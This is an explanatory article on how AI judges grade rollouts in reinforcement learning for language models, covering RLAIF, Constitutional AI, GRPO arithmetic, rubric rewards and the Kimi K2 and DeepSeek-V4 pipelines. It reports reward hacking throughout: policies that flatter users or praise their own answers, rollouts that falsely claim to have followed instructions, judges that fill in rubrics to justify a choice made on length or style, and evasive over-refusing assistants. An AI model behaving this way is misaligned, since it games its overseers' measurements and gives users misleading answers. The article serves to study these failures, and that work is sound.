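# AI Judges in Reinforcement Learning: How Models Generate and Grade Training Rollouts, and What Follows

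## How is a language model trained by reinforcement, and where do AI judges come in?

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and usually after training the model to imitate example answers. The scores can come from people, a program that checks the answer, or another AI model. When they come from an AI model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

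In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, anything from a one-line answer to hours of tool use. The reward is the number a rollout receives. A judge is an AI model whose verdict on a rollout serves as all or part of the reward.

### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses as an example a request to explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics. The policy answers the request several times, and the answers differ because its word choices are partly random. Suppose there are four answers. One defines the term and illustrates it with a student who gives up an hour's wages to study. Another defines it without an example, a third rambles, and the last confuses opportunity cost with price. A judge reads them and scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 (invented numbers,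 but typical in form).

The average is 0.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. These differences are the advantages, and the average is the baseline. The update to the policy's weights $\theta$ then follows a simple rule,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $A$ its advantage and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives that answer. The gradient term is the direction in which to nudge the weights so that $y$ becomes more likely. The advantage says how hard to push, and a negative one turns the push around. Without a baseline all four answers here would get a push upwards, since all four rewards are positive, and the better ones would pull ahead only slowly and noisily. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for training reasoning, builds its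 baseline from the group in much this way and then rescales the result.

GRPO and similar methods assign the same advantage, a single number, to every word of a rollout, so a false sentence in the highest-scoring explanation becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

Two devices keep the policy from changing too fast or too far. Clipping works within a single update: once the probability of a sampled word has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the incentive to move it further drops to zero. The KL penalty works over the whole run. It measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen copy of the model it started as, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charges for the distance:

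$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over those same answers, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving the answer and the reference model's. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its log ratio is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and with $\beta$ at 0.05 this subtracts about 0.12 from its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

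Lambert notes that many recent runs that train reasoning switch the penalty off. Part of the justification is that this kind of training tends to stay close to the starting model, because the policy learns only from answers it was already somewhat likely to give. The drift is still worth monitoring, because Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the KL distance from the starting model very closely tracked how much a model forgot of its earlier skills ($R^2 = 0.96$).

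### Why grading is the bottleneck

Every step in that loop except the score is routine computation, and for some tasks the score is too. If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20 and tells the policy to put its final answer in a box, a one-line program can extract the boxed number, compare it with 77, and return 1 or 0. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a few unit tests can check that the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. Scores like these are called verifiable rewards. The term was coined by the Allen Institute for AI team that built Tülu 3, an openly documented model. The team first considered "ground truth" rewards but dropped that name because a unit test can pass many different correct programs and needs no single true answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how far this kind of reward could improve reasoning when used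 at scale, and the rest of the industry followed.

The Fibonacci example, also Lambert's, shows the limits of grading with programs. The sample solution calls itself twice at every step. It passes all three tests and earns full reward, yet it would need around $10^{21}$ function calls to compute the hundredth Fibonacci number. One more test would catch that fault, but it is much harder to write a test for whether another programmer can read the code, and harder still to write one for whether an essay is clear or an assistant has been honest about what it did.

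People can judge such things, but paying them is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs under a cent. Tülu 3's reinforcement stage, small by present standards, used about 10,000 prompts. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a single pass would need 160,000 grades, which would cost at least $160,000 from people and less than $1,600 from a model. Training on verifiable rewards may go over the same questions hundreds of times, with new rollouts each time.

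Time is the other constraint. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind point out that a single attempt at an agent's task can now run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). No person can read that fast enough to keep a training run moving. They call tasks without an answer key "fuzzy" and argue that nearly every task is partly fuzzy. For example, a coding agent should pass the tests without subverting the user's intent. They expect each generation of AI to supply the rewards for training the next. They also warn that convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task, which can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises but the work doesn't improve.

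None of the three sources of reward measures exactly what developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*$ for what developers want and $\tilde r$ for the reward they can compute, and treat human labels, AI labels and programs as lossy versions of $r^*$. A program that checks only the final number gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. An AI judge could tell them apart, but it has blind spots of its own. Developers therefore have to choose among imperfect measures, and for many tasks no checking program is available.

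### From human preferences to AI feedback

Developers first reduced the cost of human grading by training a model to stand in for the graders. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between pairs of short clips of Atari play, fitted a model to the choices, and trained game-playing agents on that model's predictions. Researchers first applied this approach to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT then established the standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT largely adopted. Workers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to reproduce the rankings. Such a model gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, a number between 0 and 1, matches the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. The policy was then trained against the reward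 model on a further 31,000 prompts.

Even in RLHF, then, an AI model assigns the rewards. People supply the labels used to train that model, usually tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked how many of those labels a model could supply. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without anyone labelling answers as harmful. They wrote 16 principles to replace those labels.

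The work had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this process for four rounds in all. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. It then criticised that answer for invading the neighbour's privacy, and its rewrite advised against the idea. A fresh model then learned to imitate the rewrites. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them and going straight to the rewrite worked nearly as well.

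The second stage used reinforcement learning. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model compared them using one principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues recorded the probability that this model assigned to each option, which worked much better than recording only its choice. They combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and used them to train a preference model (their name for a reward model). They then ran reinforcement learning against the preference model, as in RLHF, and called the method "RL from AI Feedback". The model that compared the answers never scored a rollout during the reinforcement run, and influenced the policy only through the preference model. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments, by contrast,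 the judge's decision is the reward.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method. The human labels came from an earlier period when workers simply picked the less harmful answer, which favoured evasions like "I can't answer that", whereas workers in the final test were told to mark evasions down. Bai and colleagues also report an early case of too much training on AI grades, in which the policy scolded people or ended its answers with boilerplate assuring them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

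Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Random errors average out over thousands of labels, but systematic errors do not. The evasive assistants don't fit the rule well, because their fault was systematic but came from human labels collected under poorly chosen instructions.

The term RLAIF first appeared in the Constitutional AI paper, so people initially confused the two. Constitutional AI is one method within RLAIF, the family of methods in which a model's preferences or scores supply the reward. AI feedback has not entirely replaced human graders. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic says that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution and that it uses crowd workers for preference selection.

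### Three critics, and the other places AI comes in

The literature uses the word "critic" for three different components.

In older texts on reinforcement learning, "critic" means the value model, a network that reads a prompt and the answer so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. This prediction serves as the baseline, replacing the group average in the example above. A poor value model used only as a baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the classic RLHF algorithm, needs a value model, while GRPO doesn't. The value model is typically another full-sized language model that must be held in memory.

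A critique model writes objections in plain language. In Constitutional AI, the policy's predecessor critiqued its own answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton train a separate critique model, named Bob. A model named Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob argues against the solution, and a judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice was right. Bob's objections affect Alice's reward only through the judge.

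The judge sets the reward. Its errors do more damage than a value model's because a systematic mistake in the reward changes the direction of the policy's updates, and more sampling does not average it out.

AI can do more in such a pipeline than score and critique. Consider an agent that learns to change airline bookings. A model can write the tasks, as in Constitutional AI, which added 965,442 model-written prompts to its existing set for the reinforcement stage. Another model can play the customer or produce the booking system's replies, so the agent's early attempts don't involve real passengers. The policy produces the rollouts. A model can also write the rubric, the list of criteria the judge will apply. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It includes hard rules, such as exactly five objects, each from a different culture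 and period, and softer principles, such as language that stimulates curiosity. One set of instructions for generating science rubrics specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights of 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A bad criterion distorts the grade of every rollout for its prompt, even if the judge applies it carefully.

### Counting a judge's errors

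To find out how good a judge is, experimenters run it on answers whose true verdict, the gold label, they already know. Mathematics is convenient for this, which is why so many of the experiments use it. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, 400 of them right (again, the figures are invented):

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 480 | 600 |

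The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 360 out of 400, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 120 out of 600, or 20%. Programs that grade answers have these rates too. For example, a program that looks for a boxed number will reject a rollout that ends with the correct answer written as "seventy-seven".

A quarter of the 480 answers this judge accepts are wrong. Suppose the policy gets only 100 of 1,000 answers right on a harder set of problems. If the judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. Its overall accuracy falls only from 84% to 81%.

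## How are rollouts generated and scored in current pipelines?

Developers can put the question to a judge in five main ways, and the same answer may earn a different reward under each. Take the second of the four explanations of opportunity cost above, which defines the term correctly but gives no example. (The scores that follow are invented.)

To give a single score, the judge reads the question and one answer and returns a number, such as 0.6. This takes one call per rollout.

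In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The second explanation beats the rambling one and the confused one but loses to the one about the student, so it wins two of its three comparisons and scores 0.67. Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ rollouts takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls. Judging each pair again with the answers swapped, to cancel any preference for whichever comes first, doubles the number of calls. Comparing every rollout with one fixed answer instead takes only $G$ calls.

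For a ranking, the judge reads all the answers in a group in one call and puts them in order. The developer must then convert each place into a number. If the scores are evenly spaced from 1 for first place to 0 for last, second place out of four gets 0.67.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. Suppose it has four: the answer states that opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up (weight 3), distinguishes this from the price paid (2), gives a concrete example (2) and stays on topic (1). The second explanation misses only the example, so it earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. The judge can mark all the criteria in one call or use a separate call for each, which multiplies the cost by the number of criteria.

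The last option is for the judge to compare the answer with a reference, such as a sentence from a textbook, and decide only whether the two mean the same thing. Here they do, so the reward is 1. The explanation about the student also gets 1, since the reference contains no example to match. This method needs only one judge call per rollout, but someone has to supply the reference.

| Format | Reward for the second explanation | Calls for $G$ rollouts | Calls for 16 rollouts |
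|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.6 | $G$ | 16 |
| Pairwise, every pair once | 0.67 | $G(G-1)/2$ | 120 |
| Ranking | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric, all criteria together | 0.75 | $G$ | 16 |
| Rubric, one call for each of $K$ criteria | 0.75 | $GK$ | 64 with four criteria |
| Comparison with a reference | 1 | $G$ | 16 |

For a run the size of Tülu 3's, comparing all pairs would take 1.2 million calls instead of 160,000. The number of calls only roughly indicates the compute needed, because some calls are much longer than others. When all pairs are compared, the judge reads every rollout 15 times. With a ranking, it reads each rollout once, as it does with single scores, but all of them must fit in one prompt. Sixteen agent rollouts of 100,000 tokens each come to 1.6 million tokens, too many for a model with a one-million-token limit.

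### Splitting a rubric between programs and judges

Real pipelines mix these formats. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) combines a rubric, reference answers and small checking programs to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion has a description, a weight from 1 to 3, a label marking it as essential or additional, and a reference. For some criteria, the target is a number, a time, a piece of text or a position in the image. A language model extracts the value from the rollout, and a program compares it with the target. For the other criteria, the same language model compares the rollout with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. One call to the language model covers all the criteria for a rollout, which average a little over three. Programs make the final comparison for about 61% of criteria.

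One of their examples shows why the split matters. The model had to identify the component in a diagram of a coal-fired power plant that uses coal and water to make steam. Its rollout discussed combustion at length and mentioned a "main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. A judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no answer, so the program gave it 0.

Yu and colleagues also withhold the target from the grading model when it extracts a value, because the model might copy it. They never give the model the image, because it might solve the problem itself and credit the rollout with the result. To test these precautions, they built 1,000 faulty answers. The standard set-up wrongly credited 11.5% of answers that never reach a conclusion. That rose to 15.7% when the model could see the targets and to 15.1% without the checking programs. For answers designed to trick the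 grader, the standard rate was 18.0%, and the same two changes raised it to 22.4% and 21.2%. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed between 94.6% and 95.3%, so a test on ordinary answers alone would not have shown the difference.

The scores on each criterion must then be combined into one reward. Raw scores often bunch together. For example, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch each criterion's scores across the group. If every rollout is above the pass mark, the worst moves to 0.5 and the best to 1, so 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the stretched scores, but it drops to 0 if the rollout fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This stops a rollout from making up for a wrong answer with extra detail. It can also be harsh, because a rollout that scores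 0.91 on two essential criteria gets 0 if it is the worst in its group on both.

AI models also write these rubrics. Several frontier models each draft one, and a further pass merges the drafts, keeping the criteria that most of them share. Where a trusted answer exists, the models check that it meets every essential criterion. The training does not improve the rubric writers, and Yu and colleagues warn that rubric quality can become the bottleneck.

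### Training a model to judge

A language model can act as a judge with only a prompt, but it often judges poorly. Before training, the grading model in Yu and colleagues' pipeline almost always produced the right file format, but it graded only 71.7% of criteria correctly and got every criterion right for just 51.9% of answers.

Developers train judges, and many now train generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving a verdict. The training uses the same reinforcement learning loop as the policy's. The judge receives a case with a known verdict, writes several evaluations, and is rewarded for each one that reaches the correct verdict. A program can check the verdict even when the judge is evaluating something no program could grade, such as a short story.

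Yu and colleagues take the known verdicts from several frontier models, each of which marks the same answers against the same rubric. The target for each criterion is the median of their credits, so credits of 1, 1 and 0 would give a target of 1. The training set has 18,251 examples. A judge trained to imitate the frontier models' evaluations reached 94.3% accuracy on single criteria. A judge trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for valid format and correct credits but none for the reasoning, did only slightly better, at 95.0%. Accuracy here means agreement with the frontier models, so where most of them make the same mistake, the judge learns it and the test counts it as correct.

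For conversation and writing, the known verdicts are usually preferences between two answers. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge trained on these can guess and be right half the time, so reinforcement learning rewards bad reasoning along with good. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so a policy that reaches the right one has probably done something right on the way.

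Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, tested a judge that writes its own rubric for each pair of answers, decides which answer is better on each criterion, and then picks an overall winner. The test pairs came with human preferences and comments. After imitation training, the judge picked the right winner 72.75% of the time, and 58.62% of its verdicts on single criteria were right. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the choice of overall winner raised accuracy on winners to 74.93% but lowered accuracy on single criteria to 54.28%. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that such a judge may choose on cues like length or style and then fill in the rubric to match. The figures for single criteria are less reliable, because an AI model had to convert the human comments into reference verdicts.

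Their remedy is a second model that is given the prompt, the two answers and a single criterion, but not the rest of the judge's evaluation. The judge gets extra reward for agreeing with it. Because this checker isn't shown which answer the judge prefers overall, marking every criterion in the winner's favour no longer helps the judge. The checker's weights stay frozen, which prevents the two models from drifting into agreement. Using the checker and some guidance from reference rubrics, Chen and colleagues reached 76.68% on winners and 65.75% on single criteria. After training, the judge works without the checker.

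Li and colleagues draw on human explanations instead. Of their 60,000 pairs, 12,000 come with a critique written by a person. One helper model learns from these to list the points that a sound critique should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's own critique. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the quality of the critique is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

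A critique that gets three points right, leaves one out and gets one wrong scores $6/9$, or about 0.67. The judge receives a reward of $1 + \lambda q$ for a right verdict, where $q$ is the critique's score and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique, because otherwise the judge could collect reward for plausible critiques while neglecting the verdict. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for critique quality from one of their judges, the share of its correct verdicts that rested on unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

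The policy receives only the verdict, so it is unclear whether the critique matters. Li and colleagues found that policies trained against their judge did better on three benchmarks than policies trained against a judge rewarded for verdicts alone. But their judge also gave more accurate verdicts, so the comparison can't show how much the better critiques contributed.

Both methods depend on larger AI models. Chen and colleagues trained their checker on evaluations written by a 397-billion-parameter model. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, a model turned the human critiques into rubrics before the helpers learned from them.

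### Kimi K2: simulated users and a judge that learns from programs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI laid out a full pipeline in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its trillion-parameter model of that name. Before any reinforcement learning, K2 learned to use tools by imitating rollouts, many of which came out of a simulation. Moonshot built the simulation in steps:

1. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, for fields from financial trading to robot control.
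2. It created thousands of agents by pairing sets of tools with different instructions, and generated tasks for each agent. Every task came with a rubric describing success, the expected use of tools and points to check along the way.
3. Language models played the users, with different personalities and ways of talking. A simulator played the tools. It kept track of changes from one step to the next and varied its results at random, so that some actions failed or only partly worked.
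4. A judge compared each finished rollout with the rubric for its task, and only the rollouts that passed went into the training data.

The judge in the last step filters out the rollouts it rejects, whereas in reinforcement learning a low score would push the policy away from similar attempts. If the judge wrongly accepts a rollout, K2 learns to imitate it. The loop also has few ways to catch a simulator's mistakes. If the simulated booking system accepts a request that a real one would refuse, the tool's reply may indicate success, and the user and the judge may both conclude that the task went well. Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, and for coding in particular it added real environments that run the code and the tests.

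A large part of the reinforcement stage uses checkable tasks: mathematics, logic puzzles, competitive programming, and software problems from GitHub with unit tests. Moonshot chose problems of moderate difficulty because those that K2 always or never solves provide little training signal. For a similar reason, Yu and colleagues filtered one collection of 38,870 questions, keeping the 9,551 on which at least one of eight trial rollouts earned no points on an essential criterion.

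*Kimi K2* describes AI judges even in its section headed "Verifiable Rewards Gym". A program can check whether an answer respects a length limit, but a judge decides whether it follows instructions that need interpretation. A further check looks for rollouts that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another judge checks each sentence of an answer for factual claims that aren't supported by the material K2 received.

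For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 grades its own answers. It first learns to judge during the imitation stage, from collections of preference data. In the reinforcement stage it writes several answers to a prompt, then switches roles, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. (Moonshot calls the judging role the "critic", but it is a judge and not a value model.) The update compares each answer's reward $r$ with the group's average $\bar r$, and training minimises

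$$\left(r - \bar r - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the answers, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote them. The square is smallest when the log ratio equals $(r - \bar r)/\tau$. With $\tau$ at 1, an answer that beats the average by 0.4 should become $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times as likely. A larger $\tau$ makes the change smaller.

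Moonshot continually updates this self-judge using K2's rollouts on mathematics and code tasks, where programs check which rollouts are right. The rollouts come from the current policy, so the judge keeps training on the kind of answer K2 now writes. Moonshot expects a judge that improves on mathematics to also improve on tasks with no checkable answer. This is plausible for open-ended questions that require reasoning but less obvious for humour or tone, and Moonshot's account of the method includes no measurement of the judge on either kind of task.

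The rubrics come in three groups. Core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency, and an objective tone without flattery. Human annotators write the second group for particular instructions. The third group prohibits answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good answers. Moonshot introduced these prohibitions to eliminate reward hacking, which suggests that some version of the policy had learned to get higher scores from the judge by complimenting users and praising its own answers.

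*Kimi K2* also notes that, as a side effect, the rubric may make the model sound surer than it should on ambiguous questions, because its rules penalise disclaimers and hedges and favour a single clear answer. The judge is applying the rubric correctly in this case, so the flaw is in the rubric itself.

### DeepSeek-V4: one network as policy and judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models, which return a single number, on tasks that are hard to verify. Those models need extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy acts as a generative reward model and grades rollouts with rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same network both to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek reasons that what the model learns about solving problems also helps it evaluate solutions, so it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.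 Because the policy is also the judge, the judge can't fall behind as a frozen one might, but the same misconception can turn up in both a rollout and its grade.

The model that DeepSeek released did not learn from these grades directly. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, through imitation and then GRPO. More than ten specialists then taught a single model by on-policy distillation. In this method the policy writes a rollout, each specialist computes how likely it would have been to choose each next token, and training brings the policy's probabilities closer to theirs:

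$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for the previous version. The AI grades thus influence the final model indirectly, through the specialists, much as the AI comparisons in Constitutional AI influenced the policy through a preference model. Distillation doesn't reward the final model for fooling a judge, but it can pass on any tricks the specialists learned.

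Generating rollouts at this scale can bias training even before grading begins. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. If the system restarted interrupted rollouts from scratch, short ones would finish more often. If the risk of interruption were 1% per 1,000 tokens, a rollout of 2,000 tokens would finish without interruption 98% of the time, but one of 100,000 tokens only 37% of the time. The policy would learn from too many short rollouts and drift towards writing them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes preventing this with a log that stores every token as soon as the policy produces it, so that an interrupted rollout can resume where it stopped. Moonshot's system for K2 can also pause very long rollouts and resume them in the next round of training.

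### What outsiders can check

*DeepSeek-V4* describes its judge in a single paragraph. It calls the scoring "highly robust" but gives no accuracy figure, example rubric or count of the human annotations. It also doesn't explain which verdicts count as correct when the model trains as a judge. Without these details, another laboratory could copy the general idea without being able to tell whether its own judge was as good.

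Moonshot published more, including the core rubrics, two of the prohibitions and the admission about overconfidence, in *Kimi K2*. The published list of prohibitions is probably incomplete, because Moonshot describes the rules as banning hedging in its discussion of limitations, but neither published prohibition mentions it. Moonshot's account of the self-judge also omits how often the judge is right, how many comparisons go into a ranking and how a ranking becomes a reward. K2 is no longer the company's newest model. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, again with reinforcement learning among the highlights of its post-training.

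A few developers release nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six models that, despite the name, are not derived from Kimi K2. Its developers published the training data, the logs, checkpoints from every stage, and the code for training and evaluation. For the largest model, the release includes a stage that used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. With these materials, an outsider should be able to look up how a rollout got its score, run the same grader on answers with known verdicts, and count its mistakes.

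## What does comparing answers within a group do to a judge's errors?

GRPO compares each of a judge's scores with the others in its group. This removes some of the judge's errors completely and makes others much larger. Whether an error is removed or enlarged depends mainly on whether the judge makes it on every answer to a prompt or only on some.

### From a value model to a group average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced GRPO. DeepSeek wanted an alternative to PPO that didn't need a value model, which takes extra memory and computation. A value model is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token although usually only the last token gets a score.

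GRPO can drop the value model because any baseline works if it doesn't depend on the particular answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so for any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting $b$ from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and a $b$ close to the expected reward makes single updates less noisy. GRPO estimates the expected reward by sampling $G$ answers and averaging their rewards. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, to put all prompts on the same scale:

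$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

The four explanations of opportunity cost, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, have a standard deviation of 0.34, so their advantages become 1.19, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.19. (Some versions divide by $G$ instead of $G-1$ under the root, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 7% larger.)

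In the first GRPO experiments, reported in *DeepSeekMath*, the policy wrote 64 answers to each question and a trained reward model, which could make errors, scored them. *DeepSeekMath* argues that comparison within a group suits such models because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. This training constrains only the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer about geometry without contradicting its training labels. Subtracting the group's average score removes the 5.

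### Which errors cancel

If a judge adds the same amount to every score in a group, the average rises by that amount and the advantages stay the same. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. A harsh judge and a generous one can therefore have the same effect on the policy. A judge that underrates everything written in Portuguese can also have the same effect as one that doesn't, provided that all the answers to a given prompt are in the same language.

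Comparing answers within a group corrects less well for a judge's leniency when scores hit a ceiling, or when the judge can only accept or reject. A lenient yes-or-no judge wrongly accepts some answers, which raises the rewards for those answers instead of raising every reward by the same amount.

A bias that differs between answers survives the comparison. Suppose eight answers are equally wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0.2 and a longer one 0.3. The average is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is 0.0354, so the longer answer gets an advantage of

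$$\frac{0.3 - 0.2125}{0.0354} \approx 2.47,$$

while each of the others gets −0.35. Had the judge scored the longer answer 0.9, its advantage would still be 2.47. When one answer stands apart from $G-1$ tied ones by a gap $d$, its distance from the average is $d(G-1)/G$ and the standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{G}$. The gap cancels, which leaves $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. That comes to 3.75 in a group of 16 and about 7.9 in a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this barely helps. With a constant of 0.0001, an answer that leads by a mere 0.001 still gets 1.93.

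*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to see how strong this push is. It shows that a group update initially moves the model toward a target distribution over the sampled answers, in which each answer's share is proportional to $e^{A_i}$. In the example, the longer answer's target share is 71%, up from an even share of 12.5%, though one small training step covers only a fraction of that distance. If the update subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the target share is 13.6%. Qu and colleagues describe the standard deviation as a temperature, because the target favours the top-scoring answer more sharply when the scores are closer together.

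So if the answers are otherwise tied, a judge's slight bias toward longer answers can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality would. If the answers also differ in quality, those differences increase the standard deviation of the scores, and the bias has less effect.

### One accepted answer among eight

Many judges return only 1 or 0. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, the average reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

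$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

| Accepted answers | GRPO: each accepted answer | GRPO: each rejected answer | Average subtracted only: accepted | Average subtracted only: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.54 | −1.62 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
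| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

A wrong answer that the judge accepts thus gets the most credit when the judge rejects everything else in the group, which happens mostly on hard prompts. On easy prompts, rejecting a correct answer does more harm. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) considers eight correct rollouts, one of which the grader fails by accident. The failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35 each, though all eight are correct. If the grader fails correct rollouts at random 2% of the time, such a false contrast appears in 15% of all-correct groups of eight. The share rises to 34% at a 5% error rate and 57% at 10%.

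The same formula applies to groups in which every answer is wrong. If a judge accepts each wrong answer independently with a probability of 20%, the rate in the earlier example with 1,000 answers, it creates a false contrast in 83% of these groups.

Sakib tried to make such noise cancel by having all the rollouts in a group share it. When the grader failed correct rollouts at random, it failed either all of a group's correct rollouts or none. This removes false differences in grades within groups where every rollout is correct. But in training runs with a 2-billion-parameter tool-using agent and a 10% failure rate, sharing the noise did not detectably change the speed of learning. The difference in the main measure was +0.003 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.033). The comparison used only three pairs of runs, so a modest benefit remains possible.

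### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two biases in GRPO's formula and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). One bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives different questions different weights. The other comes from dividing each answer's contribution by its length, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. An advantage of −0.5 spread over 1,000 tokens discourages each token a tenth as much as the same advantage spread over 100. Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. The update in *Kimi K2* also subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

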